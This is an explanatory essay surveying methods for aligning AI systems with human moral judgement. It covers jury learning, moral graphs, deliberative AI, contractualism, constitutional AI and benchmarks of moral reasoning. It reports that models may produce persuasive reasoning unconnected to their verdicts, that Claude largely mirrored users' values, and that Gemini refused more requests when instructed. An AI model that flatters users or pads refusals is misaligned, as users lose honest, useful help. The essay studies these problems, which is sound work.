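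The 85 per cent measures how often a different jury of the same make-up would reach the same verdict, which depends on the size of the jury. A user could easily mistake it for the level of agreement. If two-thirds of people would call the comment toxic, about 82 per cent of randomly chosen juries of 12 would have a majority for "toxic". With 101 jurors, the figure would exceed 99.9 per cent, even though the public would be just as divided.

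Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as juries mirroring the original pool of annotators would have, and using them changed the classification of 14 per cent of comments. The system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4, were off by 0.62 on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts one rating for everybody. An error of 0.62 is still large enough for the system to get many individual votes wrong, and answers to moral questions might be harder to predict than reactions to comments.

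A fixed jury would prevent the contradictions that arise when different people label linked cases, as long as the system predicted each juror's votes consistently. It wouldn't prevent the discursive dilemma, because Ben, Carla and Dev were effectively a fixed jury, and their majority verdicts about Anna's promise were still inconsistent. Developers also may not want to keep the jury fixed. Gordon and colleagues imagine a website that reserves four of the 12 seats for women when a comment concerns women's rights, and does the same for other groups when a comment concerns them. This may well be fairer, but two comments that raise the same moral question could then get different verdicts because they appeared under different news categories.

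Jury learning leaves the developer to decide whose opinions should count, which Gordon and colleagues acknowledge is a normative choice. A developer could fill the jury with people who dislike Roma tenants, and the system would predict their verdict as faithfully as any other jury's. The advantage of jury learning is that other people could see who was on the jury and object.

### Asking for reasons

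*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes a method for collecting the considerations behind people's judgements. A chatbot interviews people about how an AI system should answer a difficult request, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. For each person, it writes a "values card" that summarises what they think the AI should pay attention to when it answers. One person might want the girl to choose for herself without anyone imposing an agenda, while another might want to help her find more experienced people in her life who could give her perspective.

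Participants then see pairs of cards and say which value is wiser in that situation. Their answers form a "moral graph", in which arrows lead from each value to the ones people consider wiser. A developer could train a model to follow the values judged wisest, although the researchers left this step for later work.

They tried the method with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests. Of the participants, 89.1 per cent felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value hadn't come out as the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top, although nobody had marked these people as experts.

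This method could reduce contradictions that come from missing context, because each comparison concerns a particular situation. It may also reveal agreement between people whose slogans conflict. People who call themselves "pro-choice" and people who defer to religious authority might both accept that the girl should talk to someone she trusts. But pairwise votes about wisdom can be circular, just as votes about car crashes can, and two of the values judged wisest may still lead to different answers.

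The rise of "expert" values is the most interesting result for anyone who doubts that popular opinion is correct, because it suggests that people can recognise a better consideration even if they didn't think of it themselves. However, the evidence that these values are wiser is the participants' own judgement. The high ratings for fairness show that people accepted the procedure, which matters if an AI system is to serve them all, but people can accept a procedure as fair even when it gives a wrong answer.

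*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes the "Habermas machine", a language model that helps people revise their opinions together. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose work on communication inspired it. Members of a small group each write down their opinion on a question. The model drafts statements that the whole group might endorse, the members criticise them, and the model revises them. Tessler and colleagues trained the model to produce statements that the group would approve of most.

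Tessler and colleagues report experiments with 5,734 participants, in which British groups discussed topics such as Brexit, immigration and the minimum wage. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were also less divided afterwards, which didn't happen when people only read each other's opinions. According to the abstract, quoted in the blog post *AI system named "Habermas Machine"* (2024), the statements gave prominence to dissenting voices instead of just following the majority.

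A group that considers a whole statement may avoid the discursive dilemma. If Ben, Carla and Dev saw a draft containing all three majority verdicts on Anna's promise, they would probably notice the contradiction. But the training rewards approval, not consistency, and a vague statement can get approval easily. All three could endorse "Promises matter, but so do people's circumstances" without agreeing on anything about Anna. Different groups might also endorse statements that contradict each other.

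Deliberation lets people hear the other side, which Rawls required of competent judges, so agreement reached this way is probably better evidence of what is right than a survey. It is still weak evidence if the people most affected are absent. For example, a group of landlords could agree to turn away Roma tenants. *Computation and Deliberation*, a post on the Communications of the ACM's blog, argues that AI should support the human relationships involved in democratic participation. If that is right, people lose something when they send their opinions to a machine instead of arguing with each other, even when they like the resulting statement.

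### Asking what people would agree to

All these methods begin with what people think, whereas *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) begins with what people would agree to under fair conditions. The proposal is a form of contractualism, the view that people can justify moral principles by showing that everyone affected would agree to them. Each person must gain from the agreement, and nobody may obtain it by deception or coercion.

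One way to measure how good an agreement is comes from the mathematician John Nash. It multiplies together the gains that each person gets compared with having no agreement:

Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δu_N

Suppose a drummer and her neighbour are deciding when she may practise. If evening practice gives her a gain of 9 and him a gain of 1, the total is 10 and the product is 9. If midday practice gives each of them a gain of 4, the total is 8 but the product is 16. Nash's measure is the product, so it favours midday, which divides the benefit more evenly.

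An AI system can rarely bring everyone together to negotiate, so Levine and colleagues suggest several substitutes that take less effort. The system could simulate the negotiation using models of the people involved, ask what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or apply a rule that people had agreed on earlier. It should pick the method with the highest expected product after subtracting the effort required. Suppose applying a standing rule against evening drumming takes no effort and has an expected product of 12, while simulating a negotiation has an expected product of 16. The simulation is worth doing if its effort counts as 3, which leaves 13, but not if it counts as 5, which leaves 11.

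The result of this calculation can depend on the units. Measuring all gains and costs in units a tenth of the size makes each number ten times larger. With two people, the products then become a hundred times larger, but the costs only ten times. The rule now scores 1,200 and simulation 1,550 (1,600 − 50), so the system should simulate instead of using the rule. Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one way to express their idea, and another version might avoid this problem.

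The proposal gives rules and exceptions a common purpose. If a system represented the reason people had agreed to ban evening drumming, it could allow drumming when the neighbours were away, but that reason would not justify changing the verdict because the drums were awesome. Switching between methods can create new contradictions, however. A system that applied the rule when time was short and simulated a negotiation otherwise might forbid and permit the same act on different days. Levine and colleagues accept some loss of accuracy in return for speed. To avoid losing consistency as well, they would need a further requirement, such as checking new verdicts against earlier ones.

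Contractualism also offers an answer to the objection that popular opinion may be wrong. It adds the premise that an arrangement is justified if everyone affected would agree to it under fair conditions. The townspeople's approval of landlords who reject Roma tenants wouldn't justify the practice, because the Roma would have to agree too. This is an advantage over counting votes, but the premise is a moral theory that many philosophers reject. For example, it has trouble explaining why torturing a cat is wrong, since a cat can't agree to anything.

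The result also depends on what each person would have without an agreement. If landlords could easily find other tenants and the Roma families would otherwise be homeless, the families might be better off accepting even an overpriced flat in poor condition, which nobody with a better alternative would consider. To rule out such terms, the designers would have to decide what a fair starting point is, and they couldn't infer that from the families' willingness to sign.

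## Do language models trained on written principles reason about morality, or only sound as if they do?

The companies behind the best-known chatbots write principles for how a chatbot should behave and train it to follow them, rather than relying on votes or simulated negotiations to settle moral questions. Unlike Delphi, these chatbots give reasons for their verdicts, and many readers find the reasons as good as an expert's. But a model could learn to write convincing reasons that have no effect on its verdicts.

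### From a written principle to a trained model

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, introduced a method called constitutional AI in 2022. The constitution was originally a list of principles, and the first stage of training works like this:

1. A model answers a request, for example for help with reading a partner's private messages.
2. A program picks one of the principles and asks the model to criticise its own answer in light of it.
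3. The model rewrites the answer to meet the criticism. The program can repeat steps 2 and 3 with other principles.
4. The developers train the model on the original requests, paired with the final rewritten answers.

The second stage is preference training, in which a model replaces some human raters and picks the answer that better fits a principle.

The training examples in step 4 contain neither the principle nor the criticism. The chatbot therefore learns to answer as if it had applied the principle, without having to apply it. Delphi-Hybrid, by contrast, applied its rules to every query.

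Each rewrite also concerns a single request. Suppose two people ask whether to comfort a mother with dementia by lying to her. If the program picks a principle about honesty for one request and one about kindness for the other, the rewritten answers may conflict, and the model will train on both. Applying several principles to each answer makes such conflicts less likely, but the procedure doesn't include a check for them.

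In 2024 OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, a method for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers put the relevant part of a written specification in the prompt, and the model reasons about how it applies to the request. A second model, also given the specification, grades the results. The developers then remove the specification from the prompt and train the model on the best examples, including the reasoning. The model learns to recall the relevant rules and discuss them before it answers.

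A reader can then check whether the verdict follows from the rule. But the model might have given the same verdict without the reasoning, since turning on thinking seldom changed the verdicts in Madur's test. The reasoning may have confirmed verdicts that were already sound, or it may have justified whatever verdict the model would have given anyway.

The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 explains the reasons for its instructions and generally relies on good judgement rather than fixed rules, apart from a few absolute prohibitions. As quoted in The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, it asks for standards of honesty "substantially higher" than typical human ones. It rules out even white lies, such as claiming to love an unwanted gift. These standards apply to Claude's own statements, so Claude could refuse to tell a white lie itself and still advise a user, without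 contradiction, that the lie to the mother is permissible.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, is largely about whose instructions a model should follow. OpenAI's rules come first, then the instructions of companies that build products on the model, then the user's. On contested questions, the model should by default describe the main views fairly instead of promoting one. A model that does this gives fewer verdicts and so has fewer chances to contradict itself, but it is less helpful to someone who has to decide.

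### How readers rate the advice

Two groups of researchers have compared chatbots' advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the New York Times advice column "The Ethicist".

Dillion and colleagues (2025) asked 900 people to rate advice on 50 dilemmas from Appiah's column. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, participants rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's. Nuance was the only quality on which the ratings did not differ significantly. Some of the columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data, which partly covers the period when they were published.

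Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, avoided this problem by using 20 dilemmas that appeared after GPT-4's release. They gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example of style, so that readers would compare the advice and not the prose. The readers were members of the public, business students at the Wharton School, and a panel of academics and clergy.

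When readers scored a single piece of advice for usefulness without knowing its source, GPT-4 and Appiah did about equally well. When they saw both and had to choose, they picked GPT-4's advice 57 per cent of the time. The preference was clear only among the public (59.6 per cent). Experts chose GPT-4's advice 55.5 per cent of the time, but only 11 of them took part in this comparison, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between about 34 and 75 per cent.

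A second experiment, with 642 participants, tested whether people would accept such advice. Before seeing any, 72.6 per cent preferred a human expert to a chatbot. After reading both pieces of advice, 53.2 per cent of those who were shown the sources preferred Appiah's, compared with 46.3 per cent of those who were not.

Meincke and colleagues attribute the first drop to people seeing how good the advice was. That probably explains part of the drop, but the question also changed. The first group said whom they would like advice from, and the others said which piece of advice was more useful. Someone might want to talk to a person even if they expect a chatbot's answer to be just as useful. The seven-point difference between the last two groups is easier to interpret, because they answered the same question and only the labels differed.

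### Why a high rating doesn't show sound reasoning

The ratings support the claim that people find the advice useful when they read it. They don't support Terwiesch's stronger conclusion in Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, that everyone now has access to ethical advice of the highest quality.

Readers may be responding to how the advice sounds. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, had earlier found that American adults rated GPT-4's explanations of moral questions above those of university students. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the higher ratings to style. The Wharton researchers gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing, which weakens this objection to their study, but GPT-4 could imitate his tone and still be more fluent or more tactful.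 In an exchange with the researchers, Appiah attributed the result to the chatbot's persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average". Advice close to the average view will please many readers, whether or not that view is right.

Preference training makes this worse. If developers train a chatbot to produce answers that people rate highly, high ratings show that the training worked. They would be better evidence of sound reasoning if raters could reliably tell it from a good imitation, but nobody tested whether these raters could.

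A rater also sees only one version of each case. Suppose a chatbot gives persuasive advice on 20 letters, but would have argued just as persuasively for the opposite on five of them if they had been phrased differently. Its scores would be as high as those of an adviser whose recommendations didn't depend on the phrasing.

Some critics go further and deny that chatbots reason about morality at all. In IBM's *The AI ethics illusion*, the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone argues that language models only produce the most plausible continuation of a prompt. That description doesn't rule out reasoning, because it leaves open how the model predicts the next word. The best way to predict the end of a careful moral argument might be to work through the argument. Whether a model does this is an empirical question that neither its training method nor readers' approval can settle.

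### Testing for moral competence

Haas and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and several universities, proposed a way to investigate this question in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in Nature. They distinguish moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving acceptable answers based on morally relevant considerations. Similarly, a student who has memorised the answers to an exam performs well on it but may fail if the questions change.

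*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the three difficulties the proposal identifies. The facsimile problem is that a model may reproduce patterns from its training data instead of reasoning about the case. Moral multidimensionality means the right verdict depends on many interacting considerations, which appear alongside irrelevant details. Pluralism means a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and may have no stable view of its own.

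UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service, describes the recommended tests with help from Joshua May, a philosopher who worked on the proposal. To deal with the facsimile problem, testers should write cases that the model can't have seen and that a pattern-matcher would get wrong. In one of the proposal's examples, a father becomes a half-brother through artificial insemination, presumably because his own father donates the sperm and he raises the resulting child. A model that relied on familiar phrases might mistake this for incest and condemn it, although nobody has had sex with a relative.

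Testers should also present the same case in different words and formats. The proposal cites a study in which models gave different, sometimes opposite, answers to identical questions depending on whether they replied briefly in their own words or picked from a list. Finally, testers should add and remove details that matter and details that don't. For example, a model should judge deceiving a spouse acceptable if it is part of a surprise party, but the day of the week shouldn't affect its verdict.

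The last test needs both kinds of detail. Let R be the share of verdicts that change when a relevant detail changes, and I the share that change when an irrelevant one does. A simple score (not part of the proposal) would be

R − I

A model that condemns everything never changes its verdict, so R and I are both 0 and it scores 0. A model that answers at random between two verdicts changes its verdict half the time in both cases, so R and I are both 0.5 and it also scores 0. A model scores well only if it changes its verdict when a morally relevant detail is changed, such as the surprise party, and keeps it when an irrelevant one is changed, such as the day being Tuesday. Tests of rewording alone measure something like I, and the test that changed "wrongfully convicted" to "rightfully convicted" measured something like R.

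Testers must still decide which details are relevant, and cultures disagree about some of them. Haas and colleagues don't think a clever test can solve this, and suggest an international effort to write tests for particular cultures. That would help with customs such as eating with the left hand, but not much with disagreements within a culture, such as whether a patient's past drinking should count against them.

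There is evidence that irrelevant details can mislead models that otherwise do well. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, found that models generally did better than non-experts on standard moral scenarios, where nearly every detail is relevant. When the researchers hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, several models did worse than people. Real requests for advice are more like the second kind of scenario.

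Other researchers want to test the reasons directly. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) sorts a model's arguments into types, each with its own critical questions. For example, if a model argues that a lie will spare someone pain, one question is how likely she is to discover the lie. The idea is that imitated reasoning should fail when someone challenges a particular step. But a fluent model may be able to invent a defence for any step, as people often do. The test would be more convincing if it also checked whether the defence fitted what the model had said about other cases.

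*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) raises the further difficulty that many tests use one language model to judge another, and we can't rely on the judge unless we already know that it is sensitive to moral considerations. The paper instead asks a model which features of a case matter morally, then changes the case in ways that should make no difference and checks whether the model still picks out the same features. This method doesn't need a judge that knows the right answer, but a model could pass by consistently missing the same feature.

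These tests examine only a model's outputs, so a good enough imitation of moral reasoning would pass them all. But we also judge other people's moral competence by what they say and do, and an imitation that held up under new cases, new wordings and sustained questioning would be reliable enough for many purposes.

### Marking the reasoning

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tries to score a model's moral reasoning instead of its verdict. In some of its 1,000 dilemmas, a person wants advice, for example on whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend made out of kindness. In others, the AI must decide what to do itself, for example whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

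Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy, most of them with doctorates, wrote at least 20 criteria for each dilemma. Each criterion has a weight, from +3 for something essential to −3 for something seriously harmful. A response satisfies a negative criterion by not doing what it describes. On the scale that Chiu and colleagues describe, a response that satisfies everything gets 100 and one that satisfies nothing gets 0, which amounts to

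score = 100 × (weight of criteria satisfied) / (weight of all criteria)

where the weights count as positive. Suppose a dilemma had only three criteria, with weights of +3, +2 and −3. A response that met the first, missed the second and avoided the third would score 100 × 6/8 = 75.

The researchers applied the criteria mainly to the reasoning that models write before their final answer. A language model, GPT-oss-120b, decided whether the reasoning satisfied each one. Averaged over 14 models, the results were:

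| What the criteria cover | Satisfied (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful or illegal advice | 81.1 |
| Setting out the reasoning clearly | 53.6 |
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 52.7 |
| Helping the person decide what to do | 50.1 |
| Weighing the considerations against each other | 47.9 |

Chiu and colleagues stress the low score for weighing considerations. They report it as 41.5 per cent in the text, but the figures for individual models average 47.9 per cent. In a case about AI chess tutors, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to identify that relying on the tutor could make students worse at thinking for themselves and so hurt their results in upcoming tournaments. The high score for avoiding harm calls for some caution, because a response can satisfy a negative criterion by saying nothing.

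Scores were almost unrelated to the models' results on tests of mathematics, coding or general knowledge. Within several model families, the smallest model scored highest. The researchers suggest that small models write out more of their steps and so satisfy more criteria. They therefore calculated a second score, which divides the first by the average response length in thousands of characters. A model that scores 70 with responses averaging 2,000 characters gets 35 on this measure, while one that scores 50 with responses averaging 1,000 characters gets 50. In most families, the largest model had the highest adjusted score. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how much length is penalised, and no particular penalty is obviously right.

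### Are the criteria too demanding?

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think these results underestimate the models. An answer to a dilemma doesn't include everything its writer knows about the dilemma, so a model may lose marks for leaving out a consideration it could have named. They therefore gave models the experts' own task of writing the marking criteria.

On a sample of 100 dilemmas, the criteria written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered between 83.6 and 89.0 per cent of what the experts had written. The same models' ordinary answers scored only 68.2 to 71.9.

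This is good evidence that models can name the considerations philosophers think important, but weaker evidence that they can reason with them. The test gives credit for every item a model's list shares with the experts' list and takes nothing off for the rest, so a model that listed everything anyone might mention would score close to 100. Small models also did surprisingly well, with Mistral-7B covering 85.7 per cent, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have the relevant knowledge, but the test may instead be too easy to distinguish weak models from strong ones.

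They also report that considerations found only in the models' lists outnumbered those found only in the experts' lists by 2.26 to 1. Much of this advantage comes from points about how to think or how to present the answer, such as separating facts from assumptions. If we count only points about consequences, duties and rights, and the obligations of particular roles, the totals are nearly equal, at 1,448 for the models and 1,330 for the experts. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that someone could deny that advice about reasoning is a moral consideration.

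They got their most striking result by rewriting the experts' criteria. The instructions for *MoReBench* required each criterion to describe something most good answers would contain, whatever their line of argument. GPT-5.4 judged that 44 per cent of the criteria broke this rule and proposed more general versions, which Gemini 3.1 Pro checked. Under the revised criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

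Zhu and Lazar are right that a good answer shouldn't lose marks for taking a different approach, but making the required points more general makes almost any exam easier. For instance, "considers the tutor's effects on students" is easier to satisfy than "explains that the tutor may weaken students' independent thinking before the tournament" (both examples are invented). The experts also had instructions to make each criterion specific to the dilemma, so the rewriting removed some detail that they had included deliberately. After the rewriting, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, within three points of the best, so the scores can't show that the best models reason well.

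Zhu and Lazar point out that the debate most needs a comparison with people doing the same task. *MoReBench* contains a small one. To test their criteria, the researchers had experts write high-quality reasoning of about 500 words on 30 dilemmas. It scored 0.53 on average. Read as 53 out of 100, that is lower than the score of any of the 13 models in Zhu and Lazar's study. This could mean that the models are better than philosophers, or that the criteria reward length and thoroughness more than good judgement. The gap could also come from a difference in scale. The formula printed in the paper gives scores from −1 to 1, and on that scale 0.53 would mean satisfying about three-quarters of the criteria by weight, much like the models.

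The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they measure different abilities:

| | *MoReBench* | Zhu and Lazar |
|---|---|---|
| Main task for the model | Reason about a dilemma | List what a good answer should contain |
| A high score shows | That the model mentioned and connected the points experts wanted | That the model can name those points when asked |
| Main reason for doubt | Some criteria are too specific | Long lists and general criteria are easy to satisfy |
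| Compares verdicts on related cases | No | No |

The last row matters most for coherence. *MoReBench* deliberately doesn't reward one conclusion over another. When a second group of experts argued for the opposite conclusions on the same 30 dilemmas, their reasoning scored 0.55, almost the same as the first group's. This is a strength in a test of reasoning about hard cases, but it also means that a model could recommend opposite actions on two identical dilemmas and get full marks for both. Zhu and Lazar say that the method can't even check whether a recommendation fits the reasoning that precedes it.

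A model that knows which moral considerations matter may not give them the same weight each time. GPT-oss-20b, for example, satisfied 54.5 per cent of the *MoReBench* criteria about weighing considerations, more than GPT-5 did, but in *Incoherent by Design?* it gave conflicting answers about the remorseful employee.

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue for testing whether models' moral reasoning is reasonable and consistent, as well as whether their verdicts are correct. Researchers could easily combine the two approaches by writing *MoReBench* dilemmas in linked pairs, marking the reasoning on each as before, and adding a criterion that the two conclusions are consistent.

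### Steering a model with a system prompt

A developer can also give a model principles after training, by putting them in the system prompt. Benedict Brady's benchmark Philosophy Bench (2026) tests how much difference this makes. It presents models with 100 everyday scenarios, such as a doctor who wants to get around the rules to enrol a minor in a cancer study. Three language models then vote on whether each response was based on duties (deontological) or on outcomes (consequentialist).

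According to The Decoder, recent Claude models were the most deontological even without any such instruction. Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24 per cent of requests that would break a duty. xAI's Grok 4.2 was the most consequentialist and carried out many requests that other models refused. OpenAI's GPT-5 models mostly avoided moral language and relied on what the user wanted. These differences are roughly what one would expect from Anthropic's strict standard of honesty and OpenAI's emphasis on following instructions. But this doesn't prove that the documents caused the differences, because the companies' models also differ in almost every other way.

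Gemini 3.1 Pro shifted most when the system prompt told it to reason in terms of duties or outcomes. Across all the models, the instruction to think about duties had the stronger effect. The Decoder gives no figures for these shifts, but it reports that Gemini refused more requests after either kind of instruction, so some of its shift may reflect greater caution rather than a change of moral theory. The voting models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, also belong to families that the benchmark compares, which again raises the concern that models are judging each other.

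A shift of this kind isn't necessarily incoherent. A teacher who asks a student to judge a lie as Kant would, and then as a utilitarian would, wants two different verdicts. *MoReBench* tested this skill on 150 further dilemmas, with criteria written for particular moral theories. Models averaged about 65 per cent for utilitarian and Kantian reasoning, but 58.0 per cent for virtue ethics and 56.7 per cent for contractarianism, which bases morality on agreements that serve each person's interests. A model may therefore apply principles less well when its developer writes them in the vocabulary of one theory rather than another.

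The verdicts do conflict if the model presents them as its own view of what the user should do. Two people with the same problem could ask the same model through different companies' products. One could be told that the lie is wrong and the other that it is fine, without either knowing that an instruction made the difference.

Users may also steer a model without meaning to. IBM describes a study in which Anthropic analysed more than 300,000 conversations with Claude that involved subjective questions. Claude usually supported the values that users expressed, often repeating them, and strongly resisted a request in only about 3 per cent of conversations. Much of this agreement is harmless, since someone who asks how to strengthen their community should get an answer about community. But the study suggests that a constitution rules out certain answers more than it makes a model defend the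 same values to everyone.

### Do written principles make verdicts more coherent?

None of these studies isolates the effect of written principles on coherence. The early constitutional AI experiments measured how helpful and harmless the answers were, and the deliberative alignment experiments measured how well models followed safety rules. Philosophy Bench compares finished products, which differ in many ways besides their written principles.

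To isolate the effect of written principles, researchers would have to train several copies of one model, varying only the principles. One copy could learn from comparisons based on a constitution, another from the same number of ordinary human preferences, and a third from a constitution whose principles conflict more often. The researchers would then give every copy the same reworded and linked cases, and count the contradictions beyond those that arise from simply repeating a question.

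It isn't obvious which written principles would work best. A principle applies to many cases, so training on it could push related verdicts in the same direction, which separately chosen labels don't do. But if a document includes both honesty and kindness as principles, the model has to weigh them in each case, and small changes in wording could affect the result. Stricter rules would leave less to weigh, but they would also produce bad verdicts in cases their authors hadn't foreseen. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) suggests that researchers first check whether a model meets structural conditions for holding any set of values coherently, and only then choose which values to give it. If a model fails that check, rewriting its principles probably won't make its verdicts coherent.
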